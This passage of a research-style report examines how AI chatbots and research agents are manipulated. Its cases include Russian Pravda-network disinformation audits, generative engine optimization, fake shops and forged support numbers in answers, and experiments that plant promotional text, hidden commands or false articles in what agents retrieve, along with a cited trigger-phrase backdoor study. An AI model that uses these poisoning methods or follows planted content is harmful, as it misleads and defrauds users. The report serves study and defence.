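NewsGuard did not publish the results by product, so readers can't tell whether all ten chatbots did about equally badly or a few produced most of the failures. When it withheld these results in a June 2024 audit, NewsGuard said the problem affected the whole industry and offered each company its own scores on request. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the finding, because developers worried about unreliable sources might buy its ratings. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it would be less of a concern if outsiders could check the answers. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard released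 neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers.

They also object that the prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some real users have an agenda or want help with propaganda. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but it doesn't justify reading 33% as the share of ordinary answers that contain Russian falsehoods, as many people did.

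The 33% rate also does not prove that the network caused the failures. The network copies its claims from other sources, so a chatbot could have found the same story on RT. It could also have gone along with a leading question. NewsGuard's June 2024 audit found that chatbots repeated Russian disinformation 31.8% of the time. Between the two audits, the number of known Pravda domains and subdomains grew from 59 to 182, while the rate hardly changed. The audits did not test the same claims, so the comparison is rough, but such a small change doesn't look like the effect of a threefold expansion.

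### The Harvard Misinformation Review audit

Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, and published it that October in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They queried four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2) through their ordinary web interfaces, from Manchester and Bern. All 13 prompts were in English. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five were based closely on specific stories from Pravda sites, with details (names, figures or places) too obscure for anyone to have debunked. To allow for random variation in the answers, the researchers put every prompt to four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers.

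Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation. The rest presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more standing than it deserves. Just one answer explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

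Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids rather than grooming. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the obscure prompts, and none from the questions on widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of question. They also doubt that the chatbots were making things up, because the answers contained no invented web addresses and different chatbots supported the same false claims.

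However, the two kinds of failure came mostly from different products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, while nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Data voids may well explain why Copilot cited the network, but they do not explain where Gemini got its false answers.

The sample is small, as the paper acknowledges. Asking each chatbot the same question eight times measures how consistent its answers are, but it doesn't add new questions. The comparison between famous and obscure claims depends on three prompts for one group and ten for the other.

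### Why 33% and 5%?

The choice of claims can't explain the whole gap. The five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 false answers had been among those 160, their false-answer rate would be 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%.

The wording of the prompts probably matters, because NewsGuard used malign prompts for a third of its answers. The choice of chatbots may matter too, since six of NewsGuard's ten had no counterpart in the second study. The rules for classifying answers may also matter, as Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of confusing false claims that a chatbot repeated with those it flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so the dispute must be about borderline answers, and nobody can settle it without the transcripts.

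By late April, a search on one of NewsGuard's published examples could return press coverage of the audit, much as a search for hot-dog champions soon returned articles about the hoax. The companies had also had time to act. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses as failures. The March figure, counted the same way, was 52%, although the two tests may have used different claims.

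### Training data or live search

Discussions of the network often conflate two ways its content can reach an AI answer, through training data and through live search. The American Sunlight Project uses "grooming" to mean manipulation through training, while NewsGuard wrote of the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests live search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented NewsGuard's audit as a finding about training data. A link to a Pravda page in an answer is evidence only that the system found the page when it searched.

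Training on Pravda articles probably doesn't explain the results of the spring 2025 audits. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site as of November 2024. Models in use a few months later could have learned very little from those, though large companies also run their own crawlers.

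By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 of the site's articles. DFRLab expects this to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible, but each monthly release of Common Crawl has around two billion items, and developers filter them before training. To support its warning, DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from changing how a model describes a war covered by thousands of other documents.

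DFRLab's own tests had mixed results. The lab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening of a known article to see whether the model would complete it from memory. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so being archived is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce a text. Most of Pravda's output is newer than this model's training data, so DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda.

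A company can quickly block a domain from live search, but removing something a model has already learned may require training it again. Developers can also filter sites out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data.

### Telling flooding from scarcity

The answers about the three famous claims didn't cite the network, which is fair evidence that it can't outweigh good coverage by volume. Those are probably the claims it has repeated most often, but that is a guess because nobody counted the copies.

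The two explanations overlap on obscure claims. Alyukov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network targets data voids, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that copies everything will fill voids without targeting them, since some of its 20,000 articles every two days are bound to concern a village or a laboratory that no other outlet has mentioned. Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, similarly argues that the study doesn't contradict the broader trend that NewsGuard reported.

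It is still unclear whether fifty copies of an obscure claim mislead chatbots more often than one copy does. Researchers would have to vary the number of copies and the amount of reliable coverage separately. They could take claims that no reliable outlet has addressed, sort them by how many Pravda pages repeat them, and ask chatbots about each. The rate of false answers should rise with the number of copies if flooding works, but stay about the same if the scarcity of reliable coverage is the whole explanation. Researchers could then publish accurate articles on a randomly chosen half of the claims and ask again. Claims with many copies have probably also spread outside the network, which would confound the first comparison, so a clean test would need a closed collection of documents. Repeating the questions with web search switched off would show how much of the effect comes from training.

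Neither audit did any of this. Guerra and colleagues' experiments with single planted pages suggest that one page is often enough to manipulate an AI answer when few other pages cover the topic, which would make most of the network's output unnecessary for that purpose.

Scarcity also depends on what a system can read. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, observes that leading newspapers usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free. A chatbot can therefore find almost nothing on a subject that newspapers have covered well.

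### Later audits

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025. By Riddle's account, 18% of the answers contained pro-Kremlin narratives or links to related sources. ISD found that questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and was more affected by biased wording than the other chatbots were.

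*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes by far the largest audit. Greene and Shapiro built a system that automatically generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, and put 6,000 of them to five leading models. Their *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of answers matched a Kremlin narrative even when the question came from propaganda, and that the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news far more often. Gemini cited no Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions, so how the products rank depends on what is measured.

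Results look much worse in two other 2026 audits. The British think tank Demos examined answers about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda body that Yevgeny Prigozhin set up and the EU has sanctioned. According to a Ukrainian-language summary, InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated such claims in about 70% of answers.

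| Audit | Answers | Basis of the questions | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 15 false claims, each in three wordings | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 13 prompts on famous and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | about 3,000 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Claims in data voids | about 70% |
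| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | nearly 90,000 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news | under 10% |

GDI's 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, for example, Claude reasonably cited the Russian Defence Ministry's announcement and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Counting only answers that presented a claim as true lowers the figures to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These are still high, as the scarcity explanation predicts for questions selected in this way.

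However, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots in the foreign propaganda test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in August 2026. Millions of people see those summaries without choosing to consult an AI.

### Blocking the sites, and links from elsewhere

One obvious defence is to exclude the network's domains. GDI, which compiles such lists, tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion and for one with it. The answers agreed with the false claim about as often in both conditions, 10 of 34 in one and 13 of 34 in the other, though the numbers are too small to rule out a benefit. An aggregator's stories are by definition published elsewhere, so excluding its copies can leave the originals available. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026)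 reports an investigation by Reporters Without Borders, which found that most chatbots give users access to material from sanctioned Russian state media.

The network's stories also spread through sites that no blocklist would exclude. ISD reported in late 2025 that hundreds of English-language websites, including mainstream news outlets, had linked to the network's articles, and that most treated it as an ordinary source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, cited the network's domains. Such links may raise the network's pages in search rankings. They also put its claims, or summaries of them, on sites that AI systems have better reason to trust, and blocking the Pravda domains has no effect on those copies.

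## Marketers and fraudsters who write for AI answers

Many marketers say openly that they write for AI systems, whereas nobody outside the Pravda network can be sure that its operators do. Customers have started to ask these systems what to buy. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 British adults that the consumer group Which? surveyed in September 2025 used AI to search the web. Johnson's *3 AI Search Risks That Can Cost Brands Buyers* cites Adobe Analytics data showing that visits to American shopping sites from AI sources rose 393% between the first three months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Growth that fast usually starts from a small base, but it explains why companies pay for generative engine optimization (GEO) to reach these customers, whom fraudsters also want to reach.

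### What GEO tries to change

The term comes from a paper that Aggarwal and colleagues released in November 2023 and published in 2024. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) surveys 45 studies of the subject up to July 2026 and explains what that paper measured. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer 10,000 queries using the top five Google results for each. They then rewrote one of the five pages in various ways and compared how much of the answer was attributed to it, measured mainly by its share of the words, with words near the top counting for more.

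| Change to the page | Its share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7% |
| Citing sources | 24.6% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| Adding statistics | 25.2% |
| Adding quotations | 27.2% |

An increase from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%, the source of the "up to 40%" in much GEO advertising. Marketers often present it as a promise of ranking high in ChatGPT. But all five pages were already in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether any of these changes helps a page get into the prompt. The shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if other pages lose share. The experiment did little to ensure that the added statistics were true.

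Martinez splits the chance that an answer cites a page into three factors: the chance that the system searches the web, that the search retrieves the page, and that the answer cites the page once it is retrieved. When Schulte and colleagues repeatedly gave ChatGPT a set of Swiss queries, it did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. Suppose a system searches 42% of the time, retrieves a certain page in 5% of those searches, and then cites it half the time. The overall chance of a citation is 1.05%. A rewrite of the page that raises the last factor to 70% but lowers retrieval to 3% reduces the overall chance to about 0.88%, although it would count as a success in a test like the one from 2023.

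Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested the whole process on 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to be among the top 20 results, 16% less likely to be in the top ten after reranking, and 6% less likely to be cited in the answer. Standard tips also did badly in C-SEO Bench, a test by Puerto and colleagues. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject area brought a significant gain, none of them in question answering. The gains shrank as more competing pages adopted the same method.

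Relevance to the question and position in the prompt have the best evidence behind them. In 252,000 trials by Vishwakarma and colleagues, they were the main determinants of which page a model cited first. Wan and colleagues found that when sources disagree on a question, models strongly favour pages that address it directly, often over pages with the signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. This preference for relevance matters more for manipulation than any of the tips, because someone writing a false page can match the expected question as closely as they like. It also fits the results of the Xarumei test.

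### Evidence from commercial products

The effect of a page edit on a live product's AI answers is hard to measure because the answers change anyway. Kirsten and colleagues compared the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited two months apart and found an overlap of 18%, against 45% for ordinary Google results. Anyone who compares one answer from before an edit with one from after may mistake chance variation for the effect of the edit.

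Growth in traffic from ChatGPT can also easily be mistaken for an effect of optimisation. Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website that had optimised some of its pages for AI, and its total visits from ChatGPT increased by a factor of 5.7. But visits to the pages it had not optimised increased by a factor of 3.5 as ChatGPT grew. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation multiplied visits by 1.82. A stricter check against ordinary fluctuation gave a p-value of 0.16, which is too high to rule out chance.

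Sharma found that ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of products from 112 startups when the question named them, but brought them up in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about what to use. For Perplexity, the figures were 94.3% and 8.3%. A planted page about a new product, such as the invented supplement "Ulvexa", therefore does little until people know the product's name.

A test by the marketing agency Fractl seems to suggest the opposite. AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of its runs, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports. But that is the highest figure, and about half of the brands the models suggested changed when Fractl asked the same question twice.

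Martinez concludes that no technique in the surveyed studies has a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether AI systems find a page on their own. The experiments with hot-dog champions and other invented subjects don't contradict this, because their pages had almost no competition. A maker of running shoes, by contrast, has to displace thousands of pages, many written by people who have read about the same techniques.

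### Honest editing and manipulation

A shop that adds a correct price to its page and a fraudster who adds a false one both change the text that the model reads, and the model may respond to both in the same way. Manipulators can also go beyond false claims and write text aimed at the model itself. When Nestaas and colleagues added such text to a page about a fictitious camera, the rate at which AI systems recommended the camera rose from 34% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages and the AI products have since changed, so the result shows that the attack worked but is weak evidence of how well it would work today.

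Martinez proposes four tests for telling the two apart, all of which an honest edit should pass:

- The facts and qualifications on the page remain true.
- Readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs people and contains no hidden commands to the model.
- It discloses its commercial purpose and does not invent faults in competitors.

These are sensible rules for a well-meaning marketer, but the third is the only one a search engine can check mainly from the text. Checking the others requires knowing whether a statistic is true or who paid for a review. Google faces the same problem in enforcing its ban on manipulating AI responses. Automatic detectors can also miss false content. Nimase and colleagues tested two, one based on words and one that uses a language model to measure how unnatural a text is. At least one caught the hostile texts in most configurations,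 but some rewrites in ordinary prose got past both. Researchers class that kind of rewrite as legitimate, but a fluent false page would score much the same on such a detector.

A strict filter that removes promotional language may hide a small company that is honestly describing its products, but a lenient filter favours whoever can publish the most.

### A simulation of competing writers

If all competitors rewrite their pages to suit the same ranking, features that used to go with good pages may stop doing so. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this with 20 queries in each of six areas: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each query started with 5 to 10 pages. The simulation ran for 20 rounds, each with three steps:

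1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times in shuffled order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability, number of statistics and similarity to the query. It selects the five features that best distinguish the winners.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other pages to bring those five features closer to the winners' average.

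At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the pages from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Human raters who scored a sample agreed with it fairly well (a correlation of 0.58). Ranking was a reasonable stand-in for visibility, because pages the model cited in an answer outranked uncited ones about 85% of the time.

Gao and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between a page's resemblance to the winners and its quality. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.018 for books, 0.107 for general web questions and 0.068 on average. Rewriting alone might have caused the drop, so they repeated the simulation in three areas with randomly chosen features as the target.

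| Area | Correlation when writers copy the winners | Correlation with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 0.096 → 0.097 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 0.009 → 0.023 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 0.221 → 0.185 |

The comparison is convincing for retail but less so for debate and news. In debate, the correlation with random targets started near zero, so it had little room to fall. In news, random rewriting produced about a third of the drop.

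The pages did not get noticeably worse. Their average quality barely changed in several areas and rose in retail. The winning features became a weaker sign of quality, though they were a weak sign even at the start. The pages also hardly became more alike, and those in retail became slightly more varied, even though the full name of CHASE includes "content homogenization".

This is adversarial Goodhart with fairly honest participants. Gao and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep the facts and invent nothing, and a second model that checked 3,472 rewrites found fabrication in only 3.4%. Real manipulators would not follow that instruction, so the damage on the real web could be greater. It could also be smaller, because the writers in the simulation had unusually clear information about what wins, and the ranking model stayed the same for all 20 rounds. A search company can change its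 system once people learn to exploit it, as Google did with links.

### Fake shops

Most tests of fraud come from firms that sell protection against it. Podqi, which protects brands from counterfeits, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026 with questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It asked where to buy each brand, which other sellers carried it and which regional websites it had. About 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site, according to the fullest account of the results, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

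*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that, of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. ChatGPT warned shoppers most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. Together, these figures mean that about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site.

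Podqi counted three kinds of site as risky: shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. A criminal can't use an abandoned address to defraud anyone until they buy it, so the 9% is higher than the share of answers that could have cost a shopper money that day. The questions were also Podqi's own, and nobody knows how often real customers ask similar ones or how many of those customers lost money.

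The errors were most common where honest material was scarce. Questions about international delivery and regional sites led to risky addresses in 16% of answers, and chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that have none. A brand without a Dutch website is unlikely to publish a page saying so. In one answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Questions about products from well-known brands led to risky links about half as often as questions about products from smaller ones. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round of the test to 7% in the second, within the same month, so the numbers may already be out of date.

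Another company that sells protection, Netcraft, found much less fraud with a narrower test. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June 2026 for the login pages of large banks and retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links, with Perplexity again doing worst. The brands were large and their login pages well known, which probably explains much of the difference from Podqi's 9%. Still, the first link in one of Copilot's answers led to a copy of the Wells Fargo login page built to steal passwords.

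In 2025, Netcraft tested AI assistants that did not search the web, and 34% of the sites they gave did not belong to the right brand. Most of the dangerous ones were unused addresses that the model had made up, whereas the malicious links of 2026 led to sites that criminals were already running. Netcraft regards this as confirmation that fraudsters practise GEO, but it counted links and did not establish how they got into the answers. A fake login page may rank well in search even if nobody wrote it for AI.

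The company also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, but techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. If that rate started at the remaining 0.22%, it would have risen to 0.44%. That would be low for any one page, but fraudsters can publish thousands of pages.

When a real shop closes, fraudsters can take over its name. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it, which left no official website under the old name. This opened a data void on a subject with years of honest coverage, and customers kept looking for the shop's site. The scam-checking service Ask Silver said ChatGPT recommended fraudulent copies of the shop when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags, according to Futurism,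 which cited The Guardian.

Ask Silver also found copies of the website of Dunelm, a homeware chain that still trades, so having a live official site doesn't fully protect a retailer. OpenAI permanently removed the reported sites from ChatGPT's search index but did not describe any long-term measures against new ones, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. Removing sites one by one may not keep up if fraudsters can set up new copies faster than they are found.

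### Forged support numbers

A phone number is harder for a careful shopper to check than a web address, because it usually doesn't show who will answer. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes research by Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz on groups that plant false customer-service numbers for AI systems to repeat. Someone who asks how to cancel a flight gets the number of a professional-sounding call centre, which offers to help and then charges far more than the official fee. Gizmodo reported that Aurascape, another security company, had already found planted numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

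The researchers' detection system has found active campaigns against 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Fraudsters publish thousands of new posts every day on social media and on government and university websites. AI systems can still get the number from archived copies after a website deletes a post. These counts measure the fraudsters' effort, but finding out how often AI answers contain a forged number would require a test like Podqi's.

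This kind of repetition defeats a simple count of sources. Suppose five planted posts with the same false number reach the prompt along with the airline's own contact page. If one of the two numbers must be right and each page is right 65% of the time, counting each page as separate evidence gives the false number a probability of 0.92. Lasker told Globes that people trust such a number completely when several sources seem to corroborate it. Planting the posts on government and university websites makes this worse, because a system that gives those addresses extra weight would give it to the posts too.

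Most of the companies whose customers were at risk told the researchers that the problem was not theirs to solve because nobody had broken into their systems. Google classified the report as outside the scope of its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws, though it can still remove the posts as spam. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Asking the question many times would show how often the false number appears, and even one answer in fifty reaches many people if enough of them ask.

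No single page settles most claims, but a company's own contact page is the authoritative source for its support number. An AI system could take the number from that page and ignore all others. It would first have to identify the company's real website, and Perplexity's answer about Stüssy shows that this step can also fail.

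## Comments and false articles placed where research agents look

A chatbot that runs one search for an airline's phone number depends on what that search returns. A *deep-research agent* splits a question into parts, runs many searches over several rounds, and writes a long report with citations. As with query fan-out, each extra search gives manipulators another target. But more searching might also protect the agent, since one bad page counts for less among dozens and a later search can turn up evidence against it. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by planting false material in simulated search results.

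### How often the same pages come back

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, cryptocurrency, dating apps, restaurants in Austin and how to cancel an internet subscription. User-generated content made up 17% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 19% for STORM and 23% for OmniThink. For each agent, more than half of this content came from Reddit.

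Manipulation is easier when an agent retrieves the same pages for different questions, because a manipulator can then predict where to write. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each page's recurrence, the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves it. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. STORM retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions in all 11 topics, and the other two agents did so in 10.

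However, the questions within a topic are very similar. A language model produced most of them by rewording an original question ten times, and no topic had more than three originals. The result shows an agent tends to return to the same page when people ask the same question in different words. That is useful to a manipulator, but it does not mean one page reaches everyone who asks about vacuum cleaners.

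The number of recurring user-generated pages also depends on the topic. STORM retrieved 48 for questions about cancelling an Xfinity internet subscription but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities' websites fill those results.

Another experiment found almost no concentration. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial agent the same prompt ten times and compared the reports. The median overlap between the citations of two reports, measured as the number of shared addresses divided by the number of different addresses across the two, was just over 0.01. A single page could still recur in all ten reports, because two reports that cite 45 pages each and share one overlap by 1/89, or about 0.011. But a manipulator would have to find that page, which is harder than finding a popular thread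 about Xfinity.

### A sentence added to one page

Zhang and colleagues altered search results using software that sat between each agent and the search engine, so they posted nothing on the real web. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often in unaltered runs. Whenever a search returned that page, the software added about 13 words praising an invented product or business. In the main experiment, these words went into the snippet, the text of about 25 words that accompanies a search result. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

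The study distinguishes three outcomes. *Exposure* means that a search returned the altered page to the agent, *citation* means that the agent cited the page, and *mention* means that the invented product appeared in the report. Mentions occurred only in runs with exposure, so the overall mention rate is the exposure rate times the mention rate among exposed runs. For Co-STORM, that is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307.

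| Agent | Addresses retrieved per question | Exposure | Citation, if exposed | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The rate of mentions was 38–51% among exposed runs and 22–37% among all runs. The study's abstract describes the first range as a share of generated reports rather than of exposed runs.

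Wider searching did not protect these agents. STORM retrieved the most pages and mentioned the invented product most often, mainly because it was the most likely to find the altered page. Three agents are too few to show a general pattern, and they differ in other ways. OmniThink, for example, selects only the three most relevant passages for each section of its report, which may filter out some planted text.

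Surrounding the planted text with honest text helped only a little. In a second experiment, the agents received whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. The researchers altered three pages per topic instead of one. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the agents made a mention in 30% to 53% of exposed runs.

The subject made a large difference. Depending on the agent, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model needs more evidence to accept an unknown cryptocurrency. Adding a name to a list of restaurants or towing companies is also easier than changing the answer to a factual question, because the new name doesn't contradict anything.

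The simulation gives the manipulator some advantages. In the main experiment, the planted words appeared in the snippet every time, but a real search engine chooses which part of a page to show and might never show a late comment in a long thread. The researchers also selected pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would not have. They did not test how long such a comment would survive moderation or how soon it would enter the search index. In the experiment with whole threads, however, they put the planted words at the end, where they are least likely to have an effect.

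The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without publishing false material, so they only counted what those agents cite. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations. It cited one video, about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times. For OpenAI Deep Research, the figure was 0.4% (three of 748 citations). OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited, but the gap suggests that a company can build a research agent that relies on them very little. Neither figure measures how often a planted comment would get into a report.

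### The test on supplements

Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide companies had already been spamming a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. Some people take peptides, short chains of amino acids, as supplements. The forum's moderators banned discussion of peptides because they could not keep up with the spam, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

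Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from Reddit posts about substances backed by little or no good evidence. They asked Co-STORM these questions after planting a recommendation for a nonexistent compound. The agent retrieved the altered content for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%).

Agents mentioned the made-up compound in 46.5% of exposed runs, close to the 50.6% in the main experiment. The overall rate was lower because exposure fell from 60.6% to 21.5%. These questions came from many different posts rather than from rewordings of a few originals, so 21.5% is probably a better guide to how often agents will encounter one altered page. Even so, a 10% chance of recommending a made-up compound is high for a health question.

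Triedman told 404 Media that research agents rely on Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors to decide what is trustworthy. These volunteers have little evidence to judge by when the planted text is a single sentence. Zhang pointed out that a moderator can't forbid people to recommend restaurants because an AI might read the comment. Reddit replied that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years, and that trying to gain visibility in chatbots this way can backfire.

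### Blocking and filtering

An agent that ignores Reddit can't repeat a comment planted there. To see whether blocking such sites would make reports worse, Zhang and colleagues ran Co-STORM again without planted text and blocked eight large user-generated sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent retrieved 10.2 web addresses per question instead of 12.5, and did not search more to make up for the missing pages. A language model that graded the reports from 1 to 5 gave them an average of 4.26, down from 4.30.

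The paper concludes that blocking lowers the quality of reports, but the loss is tiny, at 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grade mostly reflects how well the model writes and is hardly affected by the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since forum users may be the only people who have described what it takes to cancel a particular subscription, but the study did not measure this loss. A blocklist also misses any editable site that is not on it.

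Filtering the retrieved text worked badly. The researchers tried detectors based on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Such detectors can catch attacks that insert near-gibberish, but the planted text here was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter that removes unpredictable text would discard honest comments first. Removing the most fluent text instead would also work poorly. Given one altered and one clean snippet, the best of the three detectors would then pick out the altered one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

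Checking the finished reports did not help either. A report that named the invented product was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clean reports being compared with one another answered differently worded questions. But a defender would not have a clean report to compare with.

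Another option is to have a language model check each retrieved passage for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would take 7–11% more model calls if it checks only user-generated pages and 33–61% more if it checks everything, but they did not test how well it works. Their evidence against filtering therefore applies only to methods that need less computation.

### One false article against several true ones

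No page contradicted the invented restaurants and supplements. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested false claims that other available pages did contradict. They generated four artificial webs with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, all about invented laws, companies and events. So that models had to rely on the articles, they removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. They put the remaining 587 questions to six OpenAI models ten times each under two conditions. The search worked normally in one condition, while in the other a false article written for that question appeared at the top of the first list of results.

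The true articles stayed available in both conditions. Models could search and read for up to 100 rounds and were prompted to be sceptical and compare sources.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

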